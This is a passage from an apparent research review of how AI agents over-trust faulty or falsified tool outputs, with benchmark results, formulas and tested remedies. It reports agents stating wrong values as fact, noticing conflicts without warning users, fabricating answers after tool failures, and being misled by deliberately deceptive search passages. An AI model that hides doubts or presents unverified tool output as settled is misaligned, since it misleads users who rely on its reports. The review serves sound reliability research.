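The agents had no way of knowing that every output in the false conditions was wrong, so they had to act on how reliable such tools usually are. With accurate search results, six of the models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, against about 53% from memory. A search engine with many more errors would still be more accurate than memory, so agents that follow the more accurate source should usually have believed it. They had even more reason to do so because the falsified results never mentioned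 the correct answer, whereas on the real web a false answer usually appears alongside the true one. Much of the 68% adoption rate therefore reflects a sensible policy applied in unusually adverse conditions.

The adoption rate also covers only cases where the tool output was false, so it doesn't measure how often agents give wrong answers in practice. If 2% of an agent's searches returned a plausible false answer, an adoption rate of 68% would make about 1.4% of its answers wrong.

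The override rate is stronger evidence of overreliance because it leaves out questions on which the agent had no better answer of its own. But the experimenters know which of the agent's own answers are correct, and the agent does not. A model that solves 93% of calculations unaided can't tell from that figure alone which of its answers are wrong. If its calculator is usually reliable, the model will do well on average by deferring to it, though a rare fault will sometimes override a correct answer.

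Repeating an absurd value is harder to excuse, because the output itself shows that something is wrong. For example, "11" can't be the name of a chancellor, however reliable the agent expects a search engine to be. The same is true of large numerical errors when a rough estimate would expose them, yet such errors still replaced 22.7% of the answers that models could work out on their own.

The missing warnings are probably the clearest failure, because the agent should have given them whichever source it was right to believe. An agent may reasonably trust the executor over its own arithmetic, but if it has found a conflict, it can still report it so that the user can check. If it doesn't, it presents a doubtful answer as settled.

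*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) counts repeating a false tool output as success. It tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The tool returned a made-up value chosen to contradict what the model probably remembered, such as a share price of $247.83 where the training data suggested about $180. The instructions for the finance tasks stated that "the tool return is ground truth" and that the model should report it even if it seemed wrong.

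Three models appear in both studies. The second column below, calculated from Soni's results, shows how often each model used the tool's value properly after calling the tool. The other columns show how often each model adopted plausible errors when Yang and colleagues tested it.

| Model | *ToolFailBench*, tool value used | Search, error adopted | Code executor, error adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
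| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 72.0% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92% | 61.4% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97% | 66.0% | 20.4% |

The models followed the tool more closely in Soni's tasks, probably because the instructions demanded it and nobody can know today's share price from memory. A model tuned to do well on one benchmark might do worse on the other, unless it learned to distinguish the two situations. Instructions alone can change how closely a model follows a tool, and they differ between tests. In *MemToC* (2026), which also compares a model's own answer with its answer after a wrong tool output, the prompt tells the model to use the output "together with your judgment".

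Models do not always follow the tool's output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases of mathematical reasoning with tools. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In long problems, a model has often committed to an argument before the output arrives, which may make the model less likely to revise it.

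### Learned tools and deceptive sources

Some tools are models that make many mistakes, so trusting them blindly should do more harm. In *When the Tool Decides*, an agent sorted research papers by subject with the help of a graph neural network that used citations between the papers. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the group of papers.

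The agent seems extremely deferential to the network, which was more accurate than the agent alone in every group. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the network got 71% right and the agent alone 42%. Agents built on two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time. Disagreeing with it lowered their accuracy to 32% and 36%, where the network scored 49%.

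The deferential agent in *When the Tool Decides* could request a score indicating where the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of queries it made a single call, read the predicted subject and stopped. This is more convincing evidence of overreliance than the paper's claim that the agent passed up better alternatives. The main alternative, a tool that looked up the subjects of neighbouring papers and reached 81% in that same group, was available only to a different agent in the comparison.

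Zhan and colleagues asked agents to judge factual claims using search results that mixed false passages with genuine ones. With clean results, their five original agents gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time. The rate was 40.2% with one false passage in ten and 57.9% with five in ten, excluding cases where an agent declined to decide. The genuine passages were therefore not enough to protect the agents. The false passages were written to deceive, so accidental errors in ordinary search results would probably do less damage.

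Newer agents did better. In a repeat with five models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average rate of wrong verdicts when half the passages were false was 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the original five. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool, and that all three Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors when allowed to reason at length. *When the Tool Decides* found that stronger models deferred more to the tool, but this trend comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, the smallest of which could barely operate the tool, so it is weak evidence about much larger models. The improvement in the other studies was only partial, since even Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of the 14 models that Yang and colleagues tested on the FreshQA questions, adopted 41.1% of the plausible errors.

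## When tool feedback is worse than none

An agent that repeats many of its tools' errors may still do better with the tools than without them, because most of their outputs are true. Testing this requires comparing the agent with the same model working from memory. Yao and colleagues did so when they introduced ReAct in 2022, and the model did not clearly do better with the tool.

### ReAct against reasoning alone

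The baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering but has no tools. A stronger version, self-consistency, samples 21 chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. These are PaLM-540B's scores, in per cent.

| Method | HotpotQA (exact match) | FEVER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
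| ReAct, falling back on self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct scored two points lower on HotpotQA and 4.6 points higher on FEVER than a single chain of thought. False tool outputs probably didn't cause the lower score, since nobody had tampered with the Wikipedia text. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed HotpotQA runs from each method. In 23% of the failed ReAct runs, a search had returned nothing useful, and the model found it hard to recover. Another 47% contained reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Although searching added other errors, none of the ReAct failures came from invented facts, which caused 56% of the failures without tools.

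The best scores came from two rules for switching between search and the model's own knowledge. The first, which did best on HotpotQA, has the agent fall back on self-consistency if ReAct has not produced an answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The second, which did best on FEVER, has the agent start with self-consistency and turn to ReAct only if the most common answer gets fewer than half of the votes.

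The first rule counts steps and the second counts votes that the model cast before any search, so neither depends on what the tool returned. If a false page quickly led the agent to a wrong answer, the first rule would keep that answer. The second rule would also keep it, if the model had been unsure enough to search.

### The missing comparison

The two-point loss on HotpotQA doesn't measure the effect of the search results alone, because the two prompts also asked for different behaviour. Yao and colleagues suggest that having to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations made the model's reasoning less flexible.

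Many later studies compare an agent whose tool works with the same agent after the experimenters have corrupted the tool. This comparison shows how much damage the corruption does, but not whether the corrupted tool is still better than no tool. Suppose an agent scores 60 with a working tool and 40 with a corrupted one. If the model scores 30 with no evidence, the corrupted tool still helps, but if the model scores 50 with no evidence, the agent should stop using the corrupted tool.

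In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues added the missing condition, in which the agent gets no evidence from its tool calls. They compared this with faithful and misleading evidence, changing only the text returned after a tool call and keeping the prompt, actions, decoding settings and eight-step limit the same. Without evidence, the agent stayed in the loop and could still call the tool, but it had to answer from its own knowledge. Any difference in the scores therefore comes from the returned text.

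For the main misleading condition, which they call "shuffled", the experimenters replaced the evidence the agent had requested with paragraphs from other pages that HotpotQA supplies with the same question. They scored the HotpotQA answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the agent's words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the agent gave.

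The three scores also determine how often a tool can mislead before it stops being worth using. Let C be the score with clean evidence, N the score with none and M the score with misleading evidence. If the tool misleads the agent throughout a share p of its tasks and works properly in the rest, the average score is (1 − p)C + pM. This is below N when

p > (C − N) / (C − M)

The last column of the table gives this break-even share, calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

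| Task and model | Clean (C) | None (N) | Misleading (M) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 73% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
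| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

Misleading evidence was worse than none in every row. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the score was 40.1 points lower with shuffled evidence than with clean evidence. Comparing both with the no-evidence score shows that 22.5 points of this drop came from losing the benefit of clean evidence and 17.6 from the harm done by shuffled evidence. Comparing only clean and shuffled evidence would not separate the two.

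The calculator row comes from a pilot on 100 school mathematics problems. The software shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated a calculation.

The break-even shares are far above the error rate of any tool in normal use, so these results aren't a reason for agents to stop searching. But they show that a more capable model can lose more from misleading results. GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from memory, so a search tool that misled it throughout about one task in five would have been no better than having no search tool. A model that resisted misleading evidence could benefit from a less reliable tool. If GPT-4o had scored 40 with misleading evidence instead of 2.8, its break-even share would have been about 51%.

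The ordering stayed the same under several changes to the set-up. With a search tool that could return exactly the right pages, Qwen2.5-7B's score with clean evidence rose to 54.9, but the model still scored 22.6 with no evidence and 4.8 with shuffled evidence. When the wrong pages came from searches limited to distractors (related pages that don't support the answer), it scored 9.5. When asked to write a plan first, it scored 47.8 with clean evidence, 16.5 with none and 0.2 with misleading evidence.

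A no-tool baseline is useful even when the tools work. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images, with such a baseline. A tool-free agent also solved 59.7% of the DeepEyesV2 cases and 79.4% of the Thyme cases in which a judge had credited the tool calls with a genuine contribution to the answer.

### Inside the failing runs

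A score of 2.8 is surprisingly low for GPT-4o, which scored 52.7 when it received nothing. The shuffled paragraphs were mostly irrelevant and contained no planted falsehoods. The eight-step limit may explain the low score. With shuffled evidence, GPT-4o took 7.81 steps on average, so at least 81% of the runs must have used all eight steps.

Many of those runs probably ended without an answer. If so, GPT-4o more often ran out of steps while still looking for the right paragraphs than was misled by the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as "floundering". The first of ReAct's switching rules was designed for this situation and might have recovered many of the answers.

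The FEVER scores support the same conclusion. A random choice among the three verdicts would be right about a third of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.1% and Qwen2.5-7B 11.0%. The agents may often have given no verdict, or replied that there was too little information to decide, which was a fair description of the evidence they had. The calculator result is a clearer case of misplaced trust, because an agent can copy a wrong number straight into its answer.

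To see when the damage occurs, Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only the first search result. For Qwen2.5-7B, this caused a large share of the total damage. They call this "concentrated anchoring", meaning that the first result sets the direction of the search before better evidence can correct it. GPT-4o mostly withstood one bad result but failed when bad results continued, which they call "distributed trust collapse". They use both terms to describe the patterns, not to identify mechanisms. This caution is sensible because running out of steps would produce the GPT-4o pattern even if the model's trust in its tool did not change.

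A simple statistical model could often predict failure from the first step alone, using features such as the length of the first thought and the overlap in wording between the question and the page the search returned. Given one failed and one successful run of Qwen2.5-7B, it gave the failed run the higher risk score about 80% of the time.

Runs in which the model wrote more words of doubt at the first step, or simply wrote more, were more likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can sound doubtful while still following misleading evidence. This fits the runs described earlier in which agents noticed a conflict and then repeated the tool's value anyway. But the association doesn't show that doubt is useless. The analysis pooled runs with clean and misleading evidence, and misleading evidence would make a model both more doubtful and more likely to fail. Hedging may therefore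 have been a correct reaction to a bad page by an agent that had no good way to act on its doubt.

### Persistent and passing errors

In all the misleading conditions in the table, the tool's output stayed misleading until the end of the task. Zhang and colleagues also tested a temporary error, in which the first search returned a misleading page and every later search worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1, well above its score of 22.3 with no evidence and not far below its clean score of 44.8. The statistical model that had predicted failure from the first step did no better than chance on these runs.

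This is in tension with the claim about anchoring. A misleading first page reduced performance by 5.7 points here, about a seventh of the drop from persistent shuffling. The two experiments may have used different methods to choose the wrong text and score the runs. Still, early anchoring looks weaker than the term implies, at least when the agent keeps searching.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at ICML 2026, reports even better recovery from a single false output. The experiment took successful HotpotQA runs, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and left the later outputs unaltered. Across 3,175 altered runs, three models and six kinds of alteration, 87.5% of the judged runs still reached the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

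The 87.5% figure measures correct final answers, not how often the agents revised their conclusions. A model that could already answer the question without the tool, or that found the correct fact on a later page, would count as having recovered even if it never detected the false output. Starting from successful runs also excludes the questions that the agents found hardest. In 54.8% of the judged runs, or about five in eight of the recoveries, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. The agents often detected missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually did not detect false evidence that was fluently written.

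Both experiments used questions that need several searches, so the agents had further chances to find the correct information. In many other tasks, an agent asks for each value only once. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built 400 such tasks from chains of simulated tools and put a fault in one tool per task. The fault was either visible, such as an error message, or silent, such as a well-formed result with a wrong value. It was also either temporary, so that a second call would work, or permanent. These are the success rates, in per cent, of two models with an ordinary prompt.

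| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.0 | 71.3 |
| Visible, passing | 49.0 | 59.8 |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0 | 30.0 |
| Silent, passing | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0 | 9.0 |

When the fault was visible, it mattered a good deal whether it was temporary or permanent, because an agent that saw an error message could try again. When the fault was silent, this made almost no difference. After a temporary fault, a second call would have returned the right value, but an agent that sees no sign of an error has no reason to call again, so it can keep using the wrong value even after the tool has recovered.

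Access to true evidence is not enough either. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) put one plausible false article at the top of the search results in an artificial internet. The accuracy of six frontier models fell sharply because the agents hardly searched any further, even though they had unrestricted access to true articles. HotpotQA agents may recover more easily because answering the question requires them to look at another page.

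One wrong observation can also have lasting effects in tasks where the agent acts on an environment. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced a single observation about a quarter of the way through ALFWorld chores. They left the simulated house unchanged, and every later observation was correct. The agent, built on Qwen3-14B, completed 61 of 75 chores with no replacement, 54 when the observation was replaced with a notice that it was unavailable, and 45 when it was replaced with the observation from two actions earlier.

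The outdated observation was therefore worse than none, even though it appeared only once. The difference is only nine chores, so its exact size is uncertain. A plausible reason is that the agent can see from the notice that it is missing something, while the old text leads it to believe it is still somewhere it has already left.

### Evidence from newer models

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested are old by late-2026 standards. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and the others have at most 8 billion parameters. The samples were also small, with 100 questions for GPT-4o and 100 problems for the calculator, though a fall from 52 correct answers to 14 is too large to be chance. The severity of the corruption is a bigger limitation, since few real tools return misleading output on every call.

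Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, under milder conditions in *AgentNoiseBench*. They had a language model rewrite user messages and tool outputs, and tuned its instructions to lower a reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. Scores fell by 20.8% on average. With noise in the tool outputs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.61 on customer-service tasks and from 0.49 to 0.37 on questions that need search.

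*AgentNoiseBench* does not test agents without tools, so it can't show whether noisy tools were worse than none. For customer service they almost certainly were not, because an agent can't look up or change a booking from memory. On the search questions, GPT-5.2 might score higher or lower than 0.37 without tools.

Most of the models in the study performed worse with noise in the middle of a run than with noise at the beginning or end, which does not fit well with a general tendency to anchor on the first result. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are still cautious early on, commit to decisions in the middle based on what they have gathered, and have few choices left near the end.

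*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compares misleading and missing feedback more directly. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. At the same point in each task, a tool returned either misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message denying access, depending on the condition. Four models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each attempted 27 tasks three times under each condition.

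| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The agents did best when the tool explicitly rejected the call. In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The arithmetic was right, and nothing in the output showed that rows were missing. In a larger set of runs with truncated or garbled data, Kaynar and colleagues found that in 91% of cases, agents repeated the faulty call at most once.

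In *AgentNoiseBench*, by contrast, tool calls that failed outright did more damage than incorrect or misleading outputs. The results probably differ because of what the agent could do after a failure. Kaynar and colleagues gave every task a second route to the answer, so the agent could switch to it when a tool refused. An agent that has no other route and can't answer from memory gains little from knowing that its tool has failed.

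*ToolGate* (2026) compares the best answers that agents working with images give just before and just after each tool call. In the 309 calls where the agent was right beforehand and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer 43 times (13.9%). This effect is much smaller than in the HotpotQA tests, perhaps because the agent could still see the image.

Yang and colleagues measured adoption rates for 14 recent models, which allow a rough version of the comparison. An answer that adopts a falsehood is wrong, so a model's accuracy can be at most 100% minus its adoption rate. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted plausible errors from search 41.1% of the time, so it answered at most 58.9% of the questions correctly with that search, compared with 69.5% from memory. By the same calculation, all 14 models did worse with the falsified search than with no search, and 12 of the 14 did worse with the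 faulty code executor than with none.

The calculation is inconclusive for the other two models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The instructions with and without tools also differed, so the comparison is not matched like the one in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, and some of the margins are only a few points. A change of wording would not easily explain the wider margins. For example, GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the calculations without tools, but could have solved at most 39.6% of those for which it received a plausible false result.

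## Ways to make agents weigh tool outputs better

An agent is better off ignoring a faulty code executor, but it would lose the benefit of working executors if it ignored them all. Evaluating a remedy for overreliance therefore requires measuring both how often agents still adopt false outputs and how accurate the agents are when the outputs are true.

### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues added three instructions separately to the prompts of six models, then measured accuracy with true tool outputs and adoption with plausible false ones. "Compare" tells the agent to find the claim its answer depends on and compare the tool's result with its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. "Verify" tells the agent to make one further check if the result conflicts with what it knows, using a different source or method instead of just repeating the call. "Disclose" tells the agent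 to report any unresolved conflict to the user and say which claim it used. The table gives averages in per cent.

| | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
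| Code executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

For search, the "compare" instruction cut adoption of falsehoods by 7.8 points and accuracy by 3.3. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of searches, or 3.3 / (7.8 + 3.3), returned plausible falsehoods. "Verify" did not measurably reduce accuracy, so it is worth using at much lower error rates, as long as the extra calls are cheap.

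The "compare" prompt lowered average accuracy in search almost entirely because of Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models lost about 0.1 points on average. In the runs with falsified results, Qwen3-30B received the false answer in only 204 of 418 runs under "compare", against about 90% of runs with the ordinary prompt. It probably answered many questions from memory instead of searching, and its answers from memory were right only 42.3% of the time.

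GPT-5.4-mini seems to have done the opposite. Its adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%, but it also received false answers on more questions than before and rarely adopted the additional ones. On the questions where it received the false answer under both prompts, adoption fell by only 3.1 points. When Yang and colleagues matched questions this way for all six models, "compare" lowered adoption by 5.3 points and "verify" by 4.0, so their effects are closer than they appear in the table.

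"Disclose" did little to reduce adoption, but it was mainly meant to produce warnings. The adoption and accuracy scores don't measure whether warnings became more common.

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler prompt that warned the agent that tool feedback may be unreliable. With 30% to 70% of search outputs corrupted, the warning raised HotpotQA scores by 2.9 to 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.4 to 4.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains were small compared with the losses the corruption caused.

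### Labels on tool outputs

A tool's provider could also tell the agent how much to trust an output. Yang and colleagues attached a label to each falsified search result and told the six models to consider the label. Some labels named a source, and others rated reliability as a number or as "high" or "low".

Source labels made little difference. The adoption rate was 75.4% with no label, 72.4% when the results were labelled as coming from Wikipedia, and 71.1% when they were labelled as coming from X. It was 70.3% with a "low" reliability label and 74.9% with a "high" one. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of them had a reliable effect.

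The models responded only weakly to the numerical labels. If a label of 0.10 means that one result in ten is right, an agent should usually prefer its own answer, since even the weakest of the six models answered 37.6% of the questions correctly from memory. Yet the models still adopted 71.5% of the false answers that carried this label. They may not have treated the number as a probability, because the prompt only called it the "stated reliability" of the result.

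Labels could be more useful in practice than in this test, because every result in a given condition carried the same label and the agent couldn't use the labels to choose between results. But Yang and colleagues tested the labels only on false results, so we don't know how much a "low" label would reduce accuracy when the result is true.

### Training on a few hundred examples

*When the Tool Decides* recommends building selective tool use into agents deliberately, because it found no sign that larger models develop it by themselves. One way to do that is further training. Yang and colleagues tried four methods on three open models:

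- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate examples, here 194 successful runs with true search results.
- SFT with recovery adds 64 runs in which the agent resisted a false result.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same false result, and makes the response that resists it more likely than the one that adopts it. There were 327 pairs.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer each of 452 questions several times, with true and with false results, and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. A correct answer scored 1 and any other 0.

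Each cell in the table shows two changes on new questions, in percentage points. The first is the change in accuracy when results are true, and the second is the change in how often false results are adopted.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| SFT with recovery | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
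| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models, but most of its effects are small enough to be due to chance. The SFT examples all came from Qwen3-30B. This may be why SFT lowered accuracy more in the other two models, which had to copy another model's way of working.

The GRPO reward has a different weakness. When every search result is false, the model can earn the reward only if it already knows the answer. If it doesn't, saying so scores 0, the same as repeating the falsehood, so the training doesn't favor admitting ignorance.

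### Training on tools that fail

A few hundred examples may be too few. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B on 54,000 runs and then gave it further practice with failing tools. They began by collecting 24,510 error messages from agents' runs on existing benchmarks and sorting them into eight families, such as timeouts, refused permissions and missing files. They then built 557 simulated environments modelled on real tool services and replaced about one in five tool outputs with an error from one of these families.

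1. Nine models attempted the tasks. An analysing model compared successful and failed runs on the same task and wrote 1,170 short recovery rules, for example when to try again and when to ask the user.
2. Qwen3-8B resumed failed runs from just before the first mistake, with the relevant rule in its prompt. Dong and colleagues kept the continuations that succeeded, deleted the rule from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the result. The model thus learned to recover without being given the rule. Other examples restarted the task from the beginning or included corrections from a simulated user, some of them deliberately wrong.
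3. The model then practised by reinforcement learning, with a quarter of its attempts in environments with failing tools. As an additional signal, the training raised the probability of the model's own words, giving most weight to those that became more likely when the recovery rules were in its context.

On the customer-service tasks in *AgentNoiseBench*, training raised Qwen3-8B's score with noisy tool outputs from 14.1 to 38.4. It also raised the score with clean outputs, from 26.2 to 62.1. The trained agent kept 62% of its clean score under tool noise, up from 54% before training. Most of the improvement came from the agent getting better at the tasks in general, and a smaller part from it coping better with noise. GPT-5.2, which had none of this training, kept 75% of its clean score.

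A more direct measure is how often noise led a run off course, regardless of the final answer. This happened in 28.5% of the trained agent's runs, compared with 56.1% of the original model's.

The errors in training were all explicit, but the falsehoods that agents most often adopt are plausible and come with no sign of error. Even so, the trained agent also beat two other agents built on Qwen3-8B when tool outputs were well-formed but misleading or incomplete, which suggests that some of what it learned carries over to silent errors. Dong and colleagues did not measure how often the agent adopted false outputs, so the size of this benefit is hard to compare with the effect of a prompt or a label.

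### What the model's activations reveal

Training and prompting would be easier if the model already represented internally that an output was false and only failed to act on it. Yang and colleagues looked for such a representation with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded the activations just after the code executor's first output, before the model wrote anything more, and used only runs in which the model went on to accept the value, whether it was true or false.

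The probes separated true outputs from false ones almost perfectly on problems they had not seen in training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

A probe learns whatever pattern separates true outputs from false ones, which may not be falsity itself, so this result does not establish that the models recognize the output as false and report it anyway. The false outputs included numbers with the wrong sign and errors of up to a hundredfold, so a probe could do well by detecting numbers that look odd for the problem. The false outputs may also have had more decimal places. The sum of two numbers with three decimal places has at most three, but multiplying that sum by an arbitrary factor usually adds more.

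The activations might also reflect a difference between the output and what the model expected. This would be closer to knowledge, but the model still could not tell from it whether the tool or its own expectation was wrong. A stricter test would include true outputs that look surprising and false ones that look ordinary.

The model might not use a signal of falsity to choose its answer, even if the signal is genuine. Yang and colleagues tested this by steering the model. They took the average difference between its activations after false and true outputs, and added it to the model's activations as it wrote. If the difference represents falsity, adding it should make the model more sceptical.

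For Qwen3-30B, a small dose reduced adoption from 58% to 45% on 100 new problems. Accuracy rose from 23% to 29% with false outputs and stayed at 100% with true outputs. Four times the dose reduced adoption to 3%, but also reduced accuracy with true outputs to 10%.

In Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, the small dose lowered accuracy with false outputs from 17% to 7%. Subtracting the difference at twice that strength should have made the model trust the outputs more, but it raised accuracy to 36% and left adoption almost unchanged. The difference therefore probably represents something other than "this output is false" in Gemma, even though the model's probe was perfect.

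### Why a good filter may not help

Suppose that an agent could detect false outputs reliably. It would still need something to answer with after rejecting one. Let C, N and M again be its scores with clean, no and misleading evidence, and let f be the share of outputs that are false. Rejecting a false output raises the expected score from M to N, while rejecting a true one lowers it from C to N. If a filter catches every false output but also rejects a share e of the true ones, then

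gain = f(N − M) − (1 − f) × e × (C − N)

The first term is the most any filter can gain by rejecting outputs, and it is small if the fallback score N is low.

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on HotpotQA. For each search, the filter drew two results separately and accepted the output if they shared at least half of all the distinct words in the pair. Otherwise, the agent received a message that there were no results. The filter never accepted a corrupted output.

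The filter rejected many true outputs. With 30%, 50% and 70% of outputs corrupted, it accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of all outputs. If f is the fraction corrupted and the two draws are corrupted independently, the chance that both are clean is (1 − f)², or 49%, 25% and 9%. The close match suggests that the filter accepted an output only when both draws were clean. It would then reject a true output whenever the second draw was false, which makes e about equal to f.

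The predictions below, in F1 points, come from the formula with e = f and the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for clean, absent and shuffled evidence.

| False outputs | Qwen2.5-7B, predicted | Qwen2.5-7B, measured | Llama-3.1-8B, predicted | Llama-3.1-8B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.6 | +0.5 | −6.8 | −1.7 |
| 50% | +3.2 | +3.6 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| 70% | +7.6 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −4.8 |

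The formula is crude because it treats each task's evidence as all true or all false, when most tasks had a mixture. Its prediction is still close for Qwen2.5-7B and has the right sign for Llama-3.1-8B, which may have lost less than predicted because it could search again after a rejection. Llama scored only 2.9 with no evidence, so the filter could raise its score very little by rejecting false evidence but could lower it a lot by rejecting true evidence.

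Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the fallback, but wrongly rejecting true outputs also reduced them. At 70% corruption, a filter that kept every true output would have gained Qwen2.5-7B about 12 points instead of 7.6, by the same formula.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer them without evidence. At 70% corruption, the filter raised the success rate by 50 points on the 60 questions the model could answer and lowered it by 5.4 points on the other 240. This contrast is partly a result of how the questions were grouped, because a filter that rejects 92% of outputs leaves the model answering with almost no evidence, which is nearly the condition used to form the groups. When they grouped the questions by a separate test of the model's memory, the gain was 27.4 points and the loss was 1.3 points. The losses were mostly small enough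 to be due to chance, and they describe the result as directional evidence because it missed a threshold they had set in advance.

### Admitting ignorance

An agent that has rejected an output and doesn't know the answer can say so. Measures such as accuracy and F1 give no credit for this, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), adds 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining to answer. Under this rule, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

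Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. It measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it lacks the correct answer. The firm found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

For an agent that rejects tool outputs, such a difference could matter as much as the filter. Suppose the agent rejects 100 outputs and can answer 50 of the questions from memory. At a rate of 92%, it would answer 46 of the other 50 wrongly and admit ignorance on 4. At 51%, it would answer about 25 wrongly and admit ignorance on about 25.

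A low rate does not imply a good fallback. On the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. An agent needs knowledge to replace a bad output with a correct answer, and it must recognise the limits of that knowledge to avoid replacing the output with another error.

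It is also uncertain whether models that admit ignorance on a knowledge test would do so during a task. In the *AgentAbstain* case where a tool had verified spatially impossible evidence, none of the eleven models challenged the result. In another case, an agent acknowledged that a tool it needed was missing, then continued with an unsuitable one.

### When a second check is independent evidence

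An agent with a weak fallback can look for other evidence before giving up. A second check is more useful the less often it confirms false values. Suppose it confirms true values 80% of the time. If it also confirms 50% of false values, because it often fails for the same reason as the first tool, agreement multiplies the odds that the value is true by 0.80/0.50, or 1.6. If it confirms only 5% of false values, agreement multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16.

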